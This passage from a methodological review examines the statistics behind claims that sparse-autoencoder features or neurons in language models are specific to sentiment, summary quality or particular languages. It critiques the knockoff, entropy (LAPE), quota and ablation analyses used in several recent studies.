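| Gene | Unit (neuron or feature) |
| Expression | Activation |
| Person, animal or culture | Independently written text or prompt |
| Cell from one animal | Token from one text |
| Diseased and healthy groups | Category and comparison data |
| Batch of samples processed together | Prompts from one template or source |

One difference from genomics is that samples are plentiful. Geneticists worry about having too few, but prompts cost almost nothing to produce. With 100,000 independent prompts per group, a test has 80% power to detect a standardized mean difference (d) of about 0.025, even after a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 tests. If activations were normally distributed, a difference of that size would mean that a random category prompt gives a higher activation than a random comparison prompt 50.7% of the time.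 Nearly every feature might pass such a test, so a p-value without an effect size is very weak evidence that a feature is specific to the category.

Prompts that are easy to generate are often similar to each other. A thousand sentences made by filling the gaps in one template are closer to a thousand cells from one mouse than to a thousand mice. Running the same prompt through a model again does not add a replicate, because the activations will be the same apart from small numerical differences. A geneticist can also sample patients from a real population, but no such population of prompts exists, so a result on textbook French may not hold for French text messages.

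Unlike SAE features, genes also exist before anyone analyses them, so two laboratories can measure the same gene. An SAE's features are estimates that depend on its training data and size, and a second training run can produce a different dictionary. The tests above take each feature as given, so even a tiny p-value is not evidence that another SAE would contain the feature.

Estimated variables can also reintroduce double dipping in a less obvious form. *Reducing double-dipping in single-cell topic models with three-way count splitting* (2026) deals with models in which a neural network estimates each cell's mix of gene programs. Even when the test uses separate data, the network can compute that mix partly from the gene under test, which creates an association between the two. Testing neurons for association with an SAE feature would have the same problem, because the SAE computes the feature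 from those neurons.

Results can be checked much faster in interpretability than in genomics. Squair and colleagues needed laboratory work on mouse tissue to check 19 genes, but a researcher with access to a model can ablate a feature or rerun the whole analysis on new prompts in minutes.

Anyone assessing a claim that a feature is specific to a category can ask:

1. Is the claim one of association, selectivity, exclusivity or causal role?
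2. How many units did the researchers test, and did they select them by an error rate or by a quota?
3. How large is the effect, and did they test it against a minimum?
4. How many independent texts did they use, as opposed to tokens or variations on a template?
5. Did they measure the chosen units on data that played no part in choosing them?
6. Which alternatives did the comparison data include, and could a confound explain the difference?
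7. What does the same analysis return under a null model, such as shuffled labels?
8. If the claim is causal, did the intervention affect the category more than other material, and more than the same intervention on random units did?

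## Sentiment and summary-quality features: does correcting for many tests change the result?

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) looked for SAE features related to sentiment in film reviews and corrected for multiple tests by controlling the FDR. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looked for SAE features related to the quality of news summaries and used an uncorrected threshold. In both cases, whether the threshold was corrected matters less than the assumptions behind the test and the wording of the conclusion.

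### How knockoffs work

Enkhbayar ran 4,096 film-review sentences, labelled positive or negative, through Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. The SAE for one of its layers has 32,768 features. Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and tested them with Model-X knockoffs. Candès, Fan and colleagues developed this method in *Panning for Gold* (2016), where it yielded twice as many discoveries as the original analysis of genetic data from patients with Crohn's disease.

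The method gives every feature a decoy and asks whether the real feature predicts the label better than its decoy does:

1. Make an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each feature. The copies have to imitate the originals so well that exchanging any set of features for their copies leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. The labels play no part in this step, so a copy can't contain any information about sentiment that the originals lack.
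2. Train one classifier to predict the label from all the features and copies together, which here means 1,024 variables. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero.
3. For each feature $j$, compute $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the coefficient of its copy.
4. Select the features for which $W_j$ is at least a threshold $\tau$.

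If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its copy, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of useless features above any value $t$ should therefore be about the same as the number below $-t$. Nobody knows the first number, but anyone can count the features below $-t$ and use that as an estimate. The threshold is the smallest $t$ that keeps the estimated share of false positives within the target $q$:

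$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

Here $N_+(t)$ is the number of features with $W \ge t$, and $N_-(t)$ is the number with $W \le -t$. The extra 1 makes the estimate slightly conservative. Unlike a quota threshold, this rule can select no features. With $q = 0.1$, if it selects any, it selects at least ten.

Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed it. For the ratio to be 0.1 or less, the numerator can be at most 12.9, so no more than 11 features had a $W$ of −0.158 or below.

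### Are the other 383 features noise?

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". But a feature can also miss the threshold because its signal is weak, and the published numbers suggest that many did. Of the 512 values of $W$, 332 were positive, which leaves at most 180 negative ones. Uninformative features should split about evenly between the two signs, so they can account for only about 180 of the positive values. The remaining positive values, roughly 152, would come from informative features. Even if all 129 selected features are informative, about 23 of the rejected ones are too. This is a low estimate, because a weakly informative feature can also have a negative $W$.

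"Useless" also has a narrow meaning here. Candès and colleagues call a variable null if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other variables are known. Suppose two features both fire on scathing reviews, and each almost determines the other. Both are strongly associated with negative sentiment, but neither adds much information once the other is known, so the method may select neither.

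Enkhbayar's method of making the copies probably weakened the test further. It uses the "equicorrelated" construction from the original knockoffs paper, Barber and Candès's *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), which gives every feature the same correlation with its copy. That correlation has to be close to 1 if some features are nearly predictable from the others. Candès and colleagues warn that this tends to happen when there are many variables, and that the test then has very low power because the classifier can barely distinguish the originals from the copies.

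Enkhbayar describes the features with the most negative values of $W$, which go down to −0.445, as actively misleading. Useless features should produce some negative values, since half of them should score lower than their copies by chance.

Enkhbayar reports a Cohen's d of 1.79 between the $W$ values of the two groups, and a ratio of 5.4 between the average $W$ of the selected features and the average size of $W$ among the others, as evidence that the selected features are clearly different from the rest. This is double dipping, because $W$ was also used to sort the features into the groups. If you drew 512 random numbers from a single normal distribution and separated the top 129, the same calculations would give a d of about 2.7 and a ratio of about 2. The reported 5.4 therefore does reflect some unusually large values of $W$, but sorting inflates both figures. The classifier's accuracy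 of 77.4% is also weak support, since Enkhbayar measured it on the training sentences.

The initial cut from 32,768 features to 512 didn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the FDR. But it limits the conclusion to 1.6% of the dictionary, the features that fire most often or most strongly. A feature that fires only on a rare type of insult would probably have been dropped. Seven of the ten features with the highest $W$ fire on more than half of the sentences, and the top one fires on 74%. Unless the sample was very lopsided, the top feature must fire on many positive and many negative reviews, so it may be associated with sentiment but is far from exclusive to either kind. The cut also changes which features count as null, since a selected feature might add nothing if the classifier also had one of the 32,256 features left out.

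### Gaussian copies of sparse features

The FDR guarantee requires copies drawn from the true distribution of the features. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with the same means and correlations. SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero, but Gaussian copies are often negative and almost never exactly zero, so many of them are easy to tell from the originals. The abstract mentions the Gaussian approximation, but the conclusion still describes the FDR control as "provable".

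Gaussian copies often work better than this suggests. In simulations in *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning* (2019), a variant of the method kept the FDR under control on variables that almost always took one of three values. In *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025), Fan, Gao and colleagues used Gaussian copies of categorical HIV mutation data, and the FDR was near the 20% target in almost all cases. They also proved that if $W$ depends only on the means and correlations, the FDR approaches its target or falls below it as the sample grows. Logistic regression depends on more than those, so the proof doesn't cover Enkhbayar's test. For such cases, Fan and colleagues conjecture that the copies have to match other properties of the data too.

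Gaussian copies also fail clearly in some cases. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) simulated data from a mixture of three Gaussian distributions. Copies that respected the mixture gave an FDR of 18%, and copies from a single Gaussian gave 56%. A feature that is off in some sentences and on in others is more like a mixture than a single Gaussian. *Rejoinder* (2019), part of a discussion of knockoffs for genetic data, adds that Gaussian copies of discrete variables often have less power than exact ones.

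So the figure of 10% for the 129 features is plausible but unproven. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) describes a way to check it, which is to keep the real features, generate artificial labels from a few features chosen in advance, run the whole procedure many times, and count how many of the selected features were not used to generate the labels. A researcher could also replace the Gaussian with a distribution that allows for many zeros, as *Variable Selection for Multi-Source Count Data with Controlled False Discovery Rate* (2024) does for biological counts. Enkhbayar did neither and reports results from a single random seed, so we don't know how much the list of 129 would change with a new set of copies.

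### A search without correction

Companies and researchers often use a language model as a judge to score texts written by other models. Haldar and colleagues tested whether such a judge contains more information about quality than its scores show. They used two open models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, to score the 1,600 summaries in the SummEval benchmark. The summaries came from 16 systems that had each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

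The researchers recorded each judge's SAE features at the last token before it gave its score. For each criterion, they used 1,280 of the summaries to look for features that fired disproportionately on summaries with high ratings (4 or 5) or low ones (1 to 3). A feature had to pass two tests. One was Fisher's exact test at 0.05, which compares how often the feature fires in the two groups, and they did not correct it for multiple comparisons. The other was a minimum effect:

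$$|h| = 2\left|\arcsin\sqrt{p} - \arcsin\sqrt{\pi_0}\right| > 0.2$$

Here $p$ is the share of the feature's firings that fall on high-rated summaries, and $\pi_0$ is the share of all summaries that are high-rated.

Haldar and colleagues call the features that passed "selective", but they deliberately set a low threshold, and passing it shows only an association. For coherence, 49% of the summaries had high ratings, and a feature could meet the minimum effect with 59% of its firings on those summaries and 41% on the low-rated ones.

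Counts like these allow a rough estimate of the FDR even without a correction. If none of the tested features were related to quality, about 5% would still pass Fisher's test, so the estimate is 5% of the number tested divided by the number that passed. The SAE for Gemma 3 has 16,384 features, but only those that fired at least once count as tests, because a feature that never fires can't pass. For coherence, 146 features fired at least once, so about 7 would pass by chance. Since 74 passed, about 10% of them may be false positives.

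Haldar and colleagues also shuffled the ratings among the summaries 199 times and repeated the selection, which gives a second estimate:

| Judge and criterion | Features tested | Selected | Expected at 0.05 (share of selected) | Selected after shuffling (share of selected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, coherence | 146 | 74 | 7.3 (10%) | 1.9 (3%) |
| Gemma 3, consistency | 152 | 87 | 7.6 (9%) | 4.6 (5%) |
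| Gemma 3, fluency | 132 | 42 | 6.6 (16%) | 4.4 (10%) |
| Gemma 3, relevance | 145 | 79 | 7.3 (9%) | 2.9 (4%) |
| Qwen 3.5, coherence | 191 | 57 | 9.6 (17%) | 3.1 (5%) |
| Qwen 3.5, consistency | 213 | 75 | 10.7 (14%) | 4.5 (6%) |
| Qwen 3.5, fluency | 208 | 60 | 10.4 (17%) | 5.7 (10%) |
| Qwen 3.5, relevance | 182 | 44 | 9.1 (21%) | 3.2 (7%) |

The first estimate is the more pessimistic one, because it treats every tested feature as unrelated to quality and ignores the minimum effect.

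A formal correction would have changed little. At least 74 of the 146 p-values for coherence in Gemma 3 were below 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off for rank 74 at an FDR of 10% is 0.1 × 74/146, or 0.051, so all 74 features would have passed. The same is true of Gemma 3's features for consistency and relevance. Keeping every feature in the other five sets would require a more lenient FDR target, up to 21%.

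### Sixteen systems and 100 articles

These estimates assume that the summaries are independent, but they are not, because each article has 16 of them. If, for illustration, a feature's activity on two summaries of the same article had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.5, and the 1,600 summaries would be equivalent to 640 independent ones.

That calculation would be right if all the summaries of an article had the same rating, but Haldar and colleagues found that the article explains almost none of the variation in ratings. High and low ratings are mixed together within each article, so differences between articles have little effect on the comparison of high-rated and low-rated summaries.

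The system that wrote the summary is a bigger problem, since it explains up to 31% of the variation. If a feature responds to the style of three systems that happen to write badly, it will look like a detector of bad writing. When both the ratings and the feature's activity are correlated within clusters, the design effect is roughly

$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho_f\,\rho_r$$

where $m$ is the size of a cluster, $\rho_f$ is the correlation of the feature's activity within a cluster and $\rho_r$ is the correlation of the ratings. The selection used about 80 summaries from each system. With $\rho_r$ = 0.31 and, again as an illustration, $\rho_f$ = 0.1, the design effect is about 3.4. The 1,280 summaries are then worth about 370, and about 29% of unrelated features would pass at 0.05 instead of 5%. For coherence in Gemma 3 that could mean more than 40 false positives among the 146 features tested, before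 the minimum effect removed any.

The shuffling test moved ratings from one system's summaries to another's, so it can't detect features that stood out merely because they recognised which system wrote a summary. Shuffling ratings only among summaries by the same system would be a better check. Those features would still pass with the shuffled ratings, so counting the features that pass would show how many of them to expect.

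Haldar and colleagues offer two reasons to doubt that the features just identify systems. They trained probes, simple models that predict the experts' ratings from a set of features, and tested them on the remaining 320 summaries. Probes that used the features selected for one criterion predicted it better than probes that used the features selected for all four. If the features only identified systems, they argue, a probe should predict every criterion about equally well. A probe trained on 13 surface properties, such as length and punctuation, also performed far worse.

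The second reason is fairly good evidence against the crudest differences in style as an explanation. The first is weaker, because a system can write fluently and still get its facts wrong, so different clues to a system's identity could be useful for different criteria. The 320 test summaries also come from the same systems and articles. A more convincing test would exclude some systems from both feature selection and probe training.

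### What the selected features have in common

To test how stable the selection was, Haldar and colleagues split the 1,280 summaries into random halves 50 times and selected features on each half separately. For the same criterion, the two selected sets had in common, on average, 86% of the smaller set in Gemma 3 and 83% in Qwen 3.5. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 43% and 25%, respectively, because the selected sets make up a large part of the features that fire at all. The halves also contain the same systems, so they are not independent replicates.

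The feature sets for two different criteria overlapped by 62% in Gemma 3 and 40% in Qwen 3.5. This supports the claim that the criteria have different sets of features, but individual features are much less specific. The average selected feature in Gemma 3 passed for two of the four criteria, so calling it a coherence feature or a relevance feature would be misleading.

The features' published labels also rarely mention coherence or relevance. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, has descriptions for 113 of the 140 different features selected in Gemma 3. Of the 140, 36 have descriptions about numbers or quantities and 21 about code or markup, such as "python code". Only a few descriptions are obviously related to evaluating a summary. A small language model wrote the descriptions from the passages of general text that activate each feature most strongly, so they may miss what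 the feature does while the model is judging. But Haldar and colleagues recorded the features just before the judge produced a number, and they suggest that the numerical ones relate to reporting a score. If so, these features are associated with quality because the score is, and it would be wrong to call them "summary-quality features".

The features that failed the test are also informative, so it would be wrong to call them "noise", as Enkhbayar did. Haldar and colleagues measured how well each probe agreed with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For coherence in Gemma 3, agreement was 0.68 for the probe using the 74 selected features, 0.62 for the one using the 72 unselected features, and 0.50 for the judge's own reported score. Across the two judges and four criteria, the unselected features always did worse than the selected ones but beat the judge's own score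 in five of the eight cases.

### Does an exploratory search need correction?

There is a reasonable case for leaving out the correction. An exploratory search is meant to find leads. A false lead does little harm if someone checks it later, whereas a strict correction can discard a real feature that nobody will look at again. It's also unclear whether the correction should cover all the features for one criterion, all four criteria, or every layer and SAE the researchers tried. And some conclusions don't depend on the individual features. The claim that a few dozen features predict the experts' ratings rests on how the whole set performs on the test summaries, and a few irrelevant features would only make the prediction worse.

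I think this defence works for Haldar and colleagues' probes but not for their counts. For example, they report that more features respond to bad summaries than to good ones in seven of eight comparisons. These counts are taken directly from the list of features, and no later step removes the false positives. The minimum effect also makes this comparison harder to interpret. For fluency, where 91% of the summaries had high ratings, a feature for good summaries can have an $h$ of at most 0.62, while one for bad summaries can reach 2.52. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain much of the difference.

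The concern about losing real features applies mostly to Bonferroni. An exploratory study can set its FDR at 20% and report that level, so readers know how many of the candidate features to expect to be false. It can also retest the candidates on new data. Retesting is harder with SummEval because new data would need expert ratings, but the researchers could still have reported a corrected p-value for each feature without collecting more data.

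Correcting for many tests limits how many of the associations on a list are likely to be flukes, provided the test itself is valid. It can't fix a test that uses the wrong copies or the wrong sample size. A feature that passes may still respond to many things besides the category.

An association that remains significant after correction is also little evidence of a causal role. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied four models on tasks such as naming the language of a country. They selected features using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and then intervened on them. In one example, Gemma 2 completed a sentence about what people in Turkey speak. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. They chose this example after seeing the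 overall results, which showed the same pattern. The feature with the highest discovery score had the largest steering effect in only three of 28 comparisons. The top feature had the largest effect in 16 when ranked by a score based on gradients, which estimate how the output would respond to a small change in the feature. Guo and colleagues still consider discovery scores useful for finding candidates, and computing the gradients takes only one extra pass through the model for each prompt.

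## Language-specific neurons and features

Language should be the easiest category to study because a sentence's language is rarely in dispute, the supply of text is almost unlimited, and translations provide comparison data with the same content. The weaknesses in this literature therefore come mostly from thresholds that return a fixed number of units, and from comparisons that leave out a related language or a second script, rather than from sampling error.

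### The entropy score

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which many later studies use or modify. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages through several open models, including Meta's LLaMA-2, and scored every neuron in three steps:

1. For each language $k$, find $p_k$, the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero.
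2. Divide each $p_k$ by the sum over all languages, so that the results, $p'_k$, add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy, $-\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$.

The entropy is 0 for a neuron that fires in only one language. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, for a neuron that fires equally often in all of them. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They also required $p_k$ to exceed a threshold in at least one language, and counted the neuron as specific to every language where $p_k$ exceeded it. The threshold was the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in the largest LLaMA-2 model.

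Here are four made-up neurons and three languages, with tau, the index of tissue specificity from genomics, for comparison:

| Neuron | French | Spanish | English | Entropy (low = specific) | Tau (high = specific) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6% | 6% | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| C | 60% | 12% | 12% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 | 0 |

The two scores rank B and C differently. Neuron C fires five times as often on French as on either alternative, but LAPE ranks it below B, which doesn't distinguish French from Spanish. The effect grows with the number of languages. With seven, a neuron that fires on 60% of French tokens and 3% of tokens in each other language has an entropy of 0.95, so it still ranks below a neuron that fires equally on two languages and never on the other five, which has an entropy of 0.69. Low entropy means that a neuron's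 firing is concentrated in few languages, not necessarily that it is selective for one.

Tang and colleagues described their neurons as preferring "one or two" languages. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, their neuron counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, but they found only about 23,000 different neurons, so the average neuron counts as specific to about 1.5 languages.

### Selecting a fixed share

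The model has 2.29 million neurons, and 1% of that is 22,900. The figure of 23,000 language-specific neurons therefore comes from the researchers' choice to select 1% of neurons, and doesn't measure how many such neurons the model has.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model, and reported the counts at five different cut-offs. They also tried to force the model to answer in a chosen language by switching off the neurons of the question's language and boosting those of the target:

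| Share of neurons kept | "French" | "English" | "Tibetan" | Answers in the target language, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 269 | 61 | 1,492 | 42.3% |
| 2% | 615 | 88 | 2,687 | 48.0% |
| 3% | 988 | 116 | 3,723 | 52.3% |
| 4% | 1,376 | 140 | 4,708 | 54.7% |
| 5% | 1,786 | 151 | 5,687 | 55.4% |

The model has 269 or 1,786 French neurons, depending on the cut-off. The steering results don't suggest a natural cut-off either, because success keeps rising as the cut-off is loosened, though by less each time. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, calls the method highly dependent on its thresholds.

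A quota would return neurons even if none were specific. If someone shuffled the language labels among the documents, every neuron would fire about equally often in every "language", but 1% of them would still have the lowest entropy. The activation bar wouldn't rule them out, because it is also a percentile and about 5% of neurons would always clear it. But a neuron that cleared the bar in one shuffled language would clear it in nearly all of them, so the average selected neuron would count as specific to almost seven languages. The actual average is 1.5, which is good evidence that most of the neurons on the list do distinguish between languages.

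The list also depends on which languages are compared. Hindi and Marathi are both written in Devanagari. A neuron that responds to Devanagari looks specific to Hindi in Gurgurov and colleagues' set of 21 languages, which doesn't include Marathi, but would look less specific if they added Marathi. Within that set, Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons at the 1% cut, more than two-thirds of each language's total.

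### Removing the neurons

Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and measured the effect in two ways, one of which was perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text. In the smallest LLaMA-2 model, removing one language's neurons raised perplexity mostly in that language, though removing Chinese neurons also affected Japanese, and vice versa.

The other test gives a less tidy picture. The largest LLaMA-2 model answered open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. These are the changes in the average grade for five of the languages:

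| Neurons removed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.12 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −1.02 |

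The selected neurons clearly matter more than random ones. But removing the Spanish neurons harmed French at least as much as Spanish, and removing the Vietnamese neurons harmed French, Spanish and Vietnamese about equally. Differences of a tenth of a point may be noise, and Japanese had less room to drop because its grade started at 2.86. Even so, only the Chinese neurons look specific to their language by a wide margin on this test. Tang and colleagues note that about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons are the same, probably because the two languages share characters.

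### SAE features ranked by mean difference

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for SAE features instead, in two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They used Flores-200, a collection of English sentences with translations into 200 languages, and took the first 100 sentences in each of ten languages. The score of feature $s$ for language $L$ is

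$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k \neq L} \mu_s^k$$

where $\mu_s^k$ is the feature's average activation in language $k$. They ranked all the features of a layer by this score and called the top ones language-specific.

For comparison, they plotted one random feature, number 2000, whose score was too small to see. The best of thousands of features will beat a random one by luck alone, so this test is very easy to pass. A fairer null would be the highest score among all the features after shuffling the language labels. With 100 sentences in one language and 900 in the others, the best of 16,384 unrelated features would reach a Cohen's d of about 0.4, under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for 50 French and 50 English prompts.

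Chance is still unlikely to explain the strongest features. Deng and colleagues show one in Gemma 2 2B whose average activation is high on Chinese and very low on the other nine languages. Their later experiments also used 500 different sentences, so those results avoid double dipping.

The larger problem, which tau shares, is that a strong response to a second language barely lowers the score. A feature that averages 10 on Spanish, 9 on French and 0 elsewhere scores 9 for Spanish, higher than a feature that averages 8 on Spanish and 0 elsewhere. The first feature also scores 7.9 for French, so it may top the lists for both languages.

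In layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two Spanish features. Deng and colleagues report this overlap to explain why removing French features in some layers also damaged Spanish. But it also means that these features aren't specific to French, and that their summary claim that removing a language's features significantly harms only that language is too strong.

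Their ablation removed a language's top two features by deleting the component of the layer's activations along those features' directions. The model's prediction error rose much more on the target language than on others. Removing both French features together sometimes raised the error on French by more than the two separate removals combined, while for Spanish and Japanese the increase was about the sum. They compared the effects across languages but not with the effect of removing random directions. The method can also remove part of other features that have a component along the same directions.

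Deng and colleagues tested whether the features merely recognise words. GPT-4o wrote five sentences per language, each ending in a noun, and the researchers replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. A French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more at the end of a Spanish sentence than on its own, though less than a Spanish noun did. It also activated the feature for its own language less than it did on its own. Both effects were larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. Five sentences per language is a very small sample, but the pattern recurs in other languages and models. A simple detector of Spanish words wouldn't produce it, so the features seem to track the language of the surrounding text.

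### Two attempts to improve the selection

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted LAPE to SAE features and replaced the quota with fixed cut-offs. Their method, SAE-LAPE, keeps a feature if it fires on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language, and if its firing rate in every other language is less than half of its highest rate. Unlike a quota, these cut-offs could have returned no features. In Llama 3.2 1B, with 15 languages, they returned 540 out of about two million.

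The rules also exclude features that respond equally to two languages, which LAPE would accept. But "less than half" is a lenient standard when there are 14 other languages. A feature that fires on 60% of French tokens and 29% of tokens in each of the others would pass, yet in a text with equal amounts of all 15 languages, only 13% of the feature's firings would be on French. The 98% rule also excludes rarely active features, such as one for a single French verb form.

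Some of the 540 features fire most strongly on unexpected text. A "Turkish" feature also fires on verb endings in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" one fires strongly on parts of Bulgarian words. Two "Korean" features have automatically written descriptions about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. Those descriptions must be too narrow, because a feature has to fire in 98% of the Korean examples to be on the list, and few of those examples can be about King Sejong.

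Andrylie and colleagues also tested the features on a separate dataset, guessing each text's language from which language's features fired most often. In Llama 3.2 1B, this did slightly worse than fastText, a standard language-identification tool, and much better than the same method with LAPE neurons. In Gemma 2, features and neurons both did about as well as fastText overall. This is good evidence that the features are selective as a group, but a group can identify a language reliably even if each feature in it makes some errors.

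*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a different weakness. LAPE records only whether an activation is above zero. A neuron that is always positive, but much higher on English than on anything else, gets the worst possible score. The newer method compares the whole distribution of activations in each pair of languages:

$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p^k(v),\, p^{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

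Here $p^k(v)$ is the density of activation value $v$ in language $k$. The overlap $S$ is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. For each neuron, the method divides the languages into the two groups whose activation distributions overlap least and labels the neuron with the smaller group. A neuron that separates Chinese and Japanese from the rest therefore gets the single label "Chinese and Japanese" instead of being counted once for each language.

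That improves the naming, but the method still selects a fixed share of neurons, the 1% with the lowest overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B that is again 4,587 neurons, of which 2,972 separate a single language. A fixed maximum overlap, such as 0.1, would let the number vary with the model.

The results suggest that much of the LAPE list is only weakly language-specific. Of LAPE's 4,587 neurons, 3,598 aren't among the 2,972 that the other method selected. Replacing those 3,598 neurons' activations with their average on other languages raised perplexity by about 11% in the target language and 2% in other languages. Doing the same to the 989 neurons that both methods selected raised perplexity by about 30% in the target language and 0.1% in others.

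About 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese belong to a group of languages, most often Chinese and Japanese, rather than to Chinese alone. For English, by contrast, the new method found neurons that multiplied the perplexity of English Wikipedia text by more than four, while the English neurons LAPE found had no measurable effect. LAPE could not have found most of the new method's English neurons because their average activation on English is negative.

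### Language or script?

Tang and colleagues' study used Wikipedia text, so topic may be confounded with language. Vietnamese articles presumably mention Vietnam more often than French ones, so a neuron that responds to Vietnamese places could be mistaken for one that responds to the Vietnamese language. Parallel text such as Flores largely removes this problem because it has the same people, places, numbers and events in every language. Differences in script, accents, punctuation and the number of tokens per sentence remain. The text is also mostly translated from English, and may differ from what people write in their own language.

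Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested the effect of script directly. They took parallel sentences in languages such as Hindi and Chinese, converted them to the Latin alphabet with a standard program, and used LAPE and SAE-LAPE to select units separately for each version. If the units represented Hindi regardless of script, the two lists would be similar. But the units on both lists typically made up less than 30% of all units on either list, which means that for lists of equal length, fewer than half the units on one were also on the other. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi changed most of the list.

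Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap between the lists for normal and shuffled text was often above 0.7. The units therefore seem to depend more on characters and words than on grammar.

Verma and colleagues found the same low overlap in larger models that could translate romanised text reasonably well, so it is probably not just a result of the models being unfamiliar with romanised Hindi. Their description of the lists as "near-disjoint" is a little strong, though. Two random lists that each contained 1% of the units would have an overlap of about 0.005, so an overlap near 0.3 means that a substantial minority of units do track the language across scripts.

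In Llama-3.2-1B, the neurons selected for Hindi only in its native script control the output. When Verma and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations with their averages for English, the model began to write fluent English. Doing the same to the neurons selected in both scripts changed the perplexity of Hindi by only 5%.

French and Spanish share an alphabet, so script can't fully explain features specific to either language, and Deng and colleagues' experiment with nouns suggests that some features also respond to context. Measuring those features on romanised Korean or Japanese text would show how much of their response remains when the script changes.

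### Are the neurons necessary or useful?

Le and Li (2026) argue in *CRANE* that how often a neuron fires is a poor guide to whether the model's performance in a language depends on it. They set LAPE neurons in LLaMA-2-7B to zero and gave the model multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Removing the English neurons left the English score at 45.8%, and removing the Vietnamese neurons raised the Vietnamese score from 37.2% to 38.3%. Removing equal numbers of random neurons lowered the English score to 42.5% and the Vietnamese score to 36.0%.

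Their alternative selects neurons by estimating how much each contributes to the model's output. Removing the resulting Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by 14.9 points and the English score by 10.6. Le and Li call these neurons "language-selective but non-exclusive", but even the selectivity is modest in these results. The Vietnamese test is also poorly suited to this model, which scored only 12 points above chance before any neurons were removed.

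*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* reports more specific damage in Llama-3.1-8B, a stronger model. Replacing the activations of single-language neurons with their average on other languages lowered reading test scores by 4.9 points in the target language and did not change the average score in the others. On school mathematics problems, scores fell by 9.4 points in the target language and 0.2 points in the others. The study also has the best control in this literature, which shifted random neurons, matched for number and layer, by as many standard deviations as the selected ones. Shifting the selected neurons multiplied perplexity in the target language by about 3.3 and left it almost unchanged in other languages, while shifting the random ones raised it by about 1% in every language.

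The fact that changing certain neurons can harm a model's performance in a language doesn't mean that changing them can improve it. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained models on a reasoning task in English and tested them in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. Adjusting the target language's neurons improved accuracy by less than one percentage point at best and often reduced it. Training those neurons further did no better than training random ones further.

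Mondal and colleagues also found that a second selection method picked largely different neurons from LAPE. This is weaker evidence against LAPE than it sounds, because the second method ranks neurons within each language without comparing languages. The baseline in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also selects neurons within each language. It keeps every neuron that stays active throughout all the sentences of a language, which produces large sets that overlap across languages.

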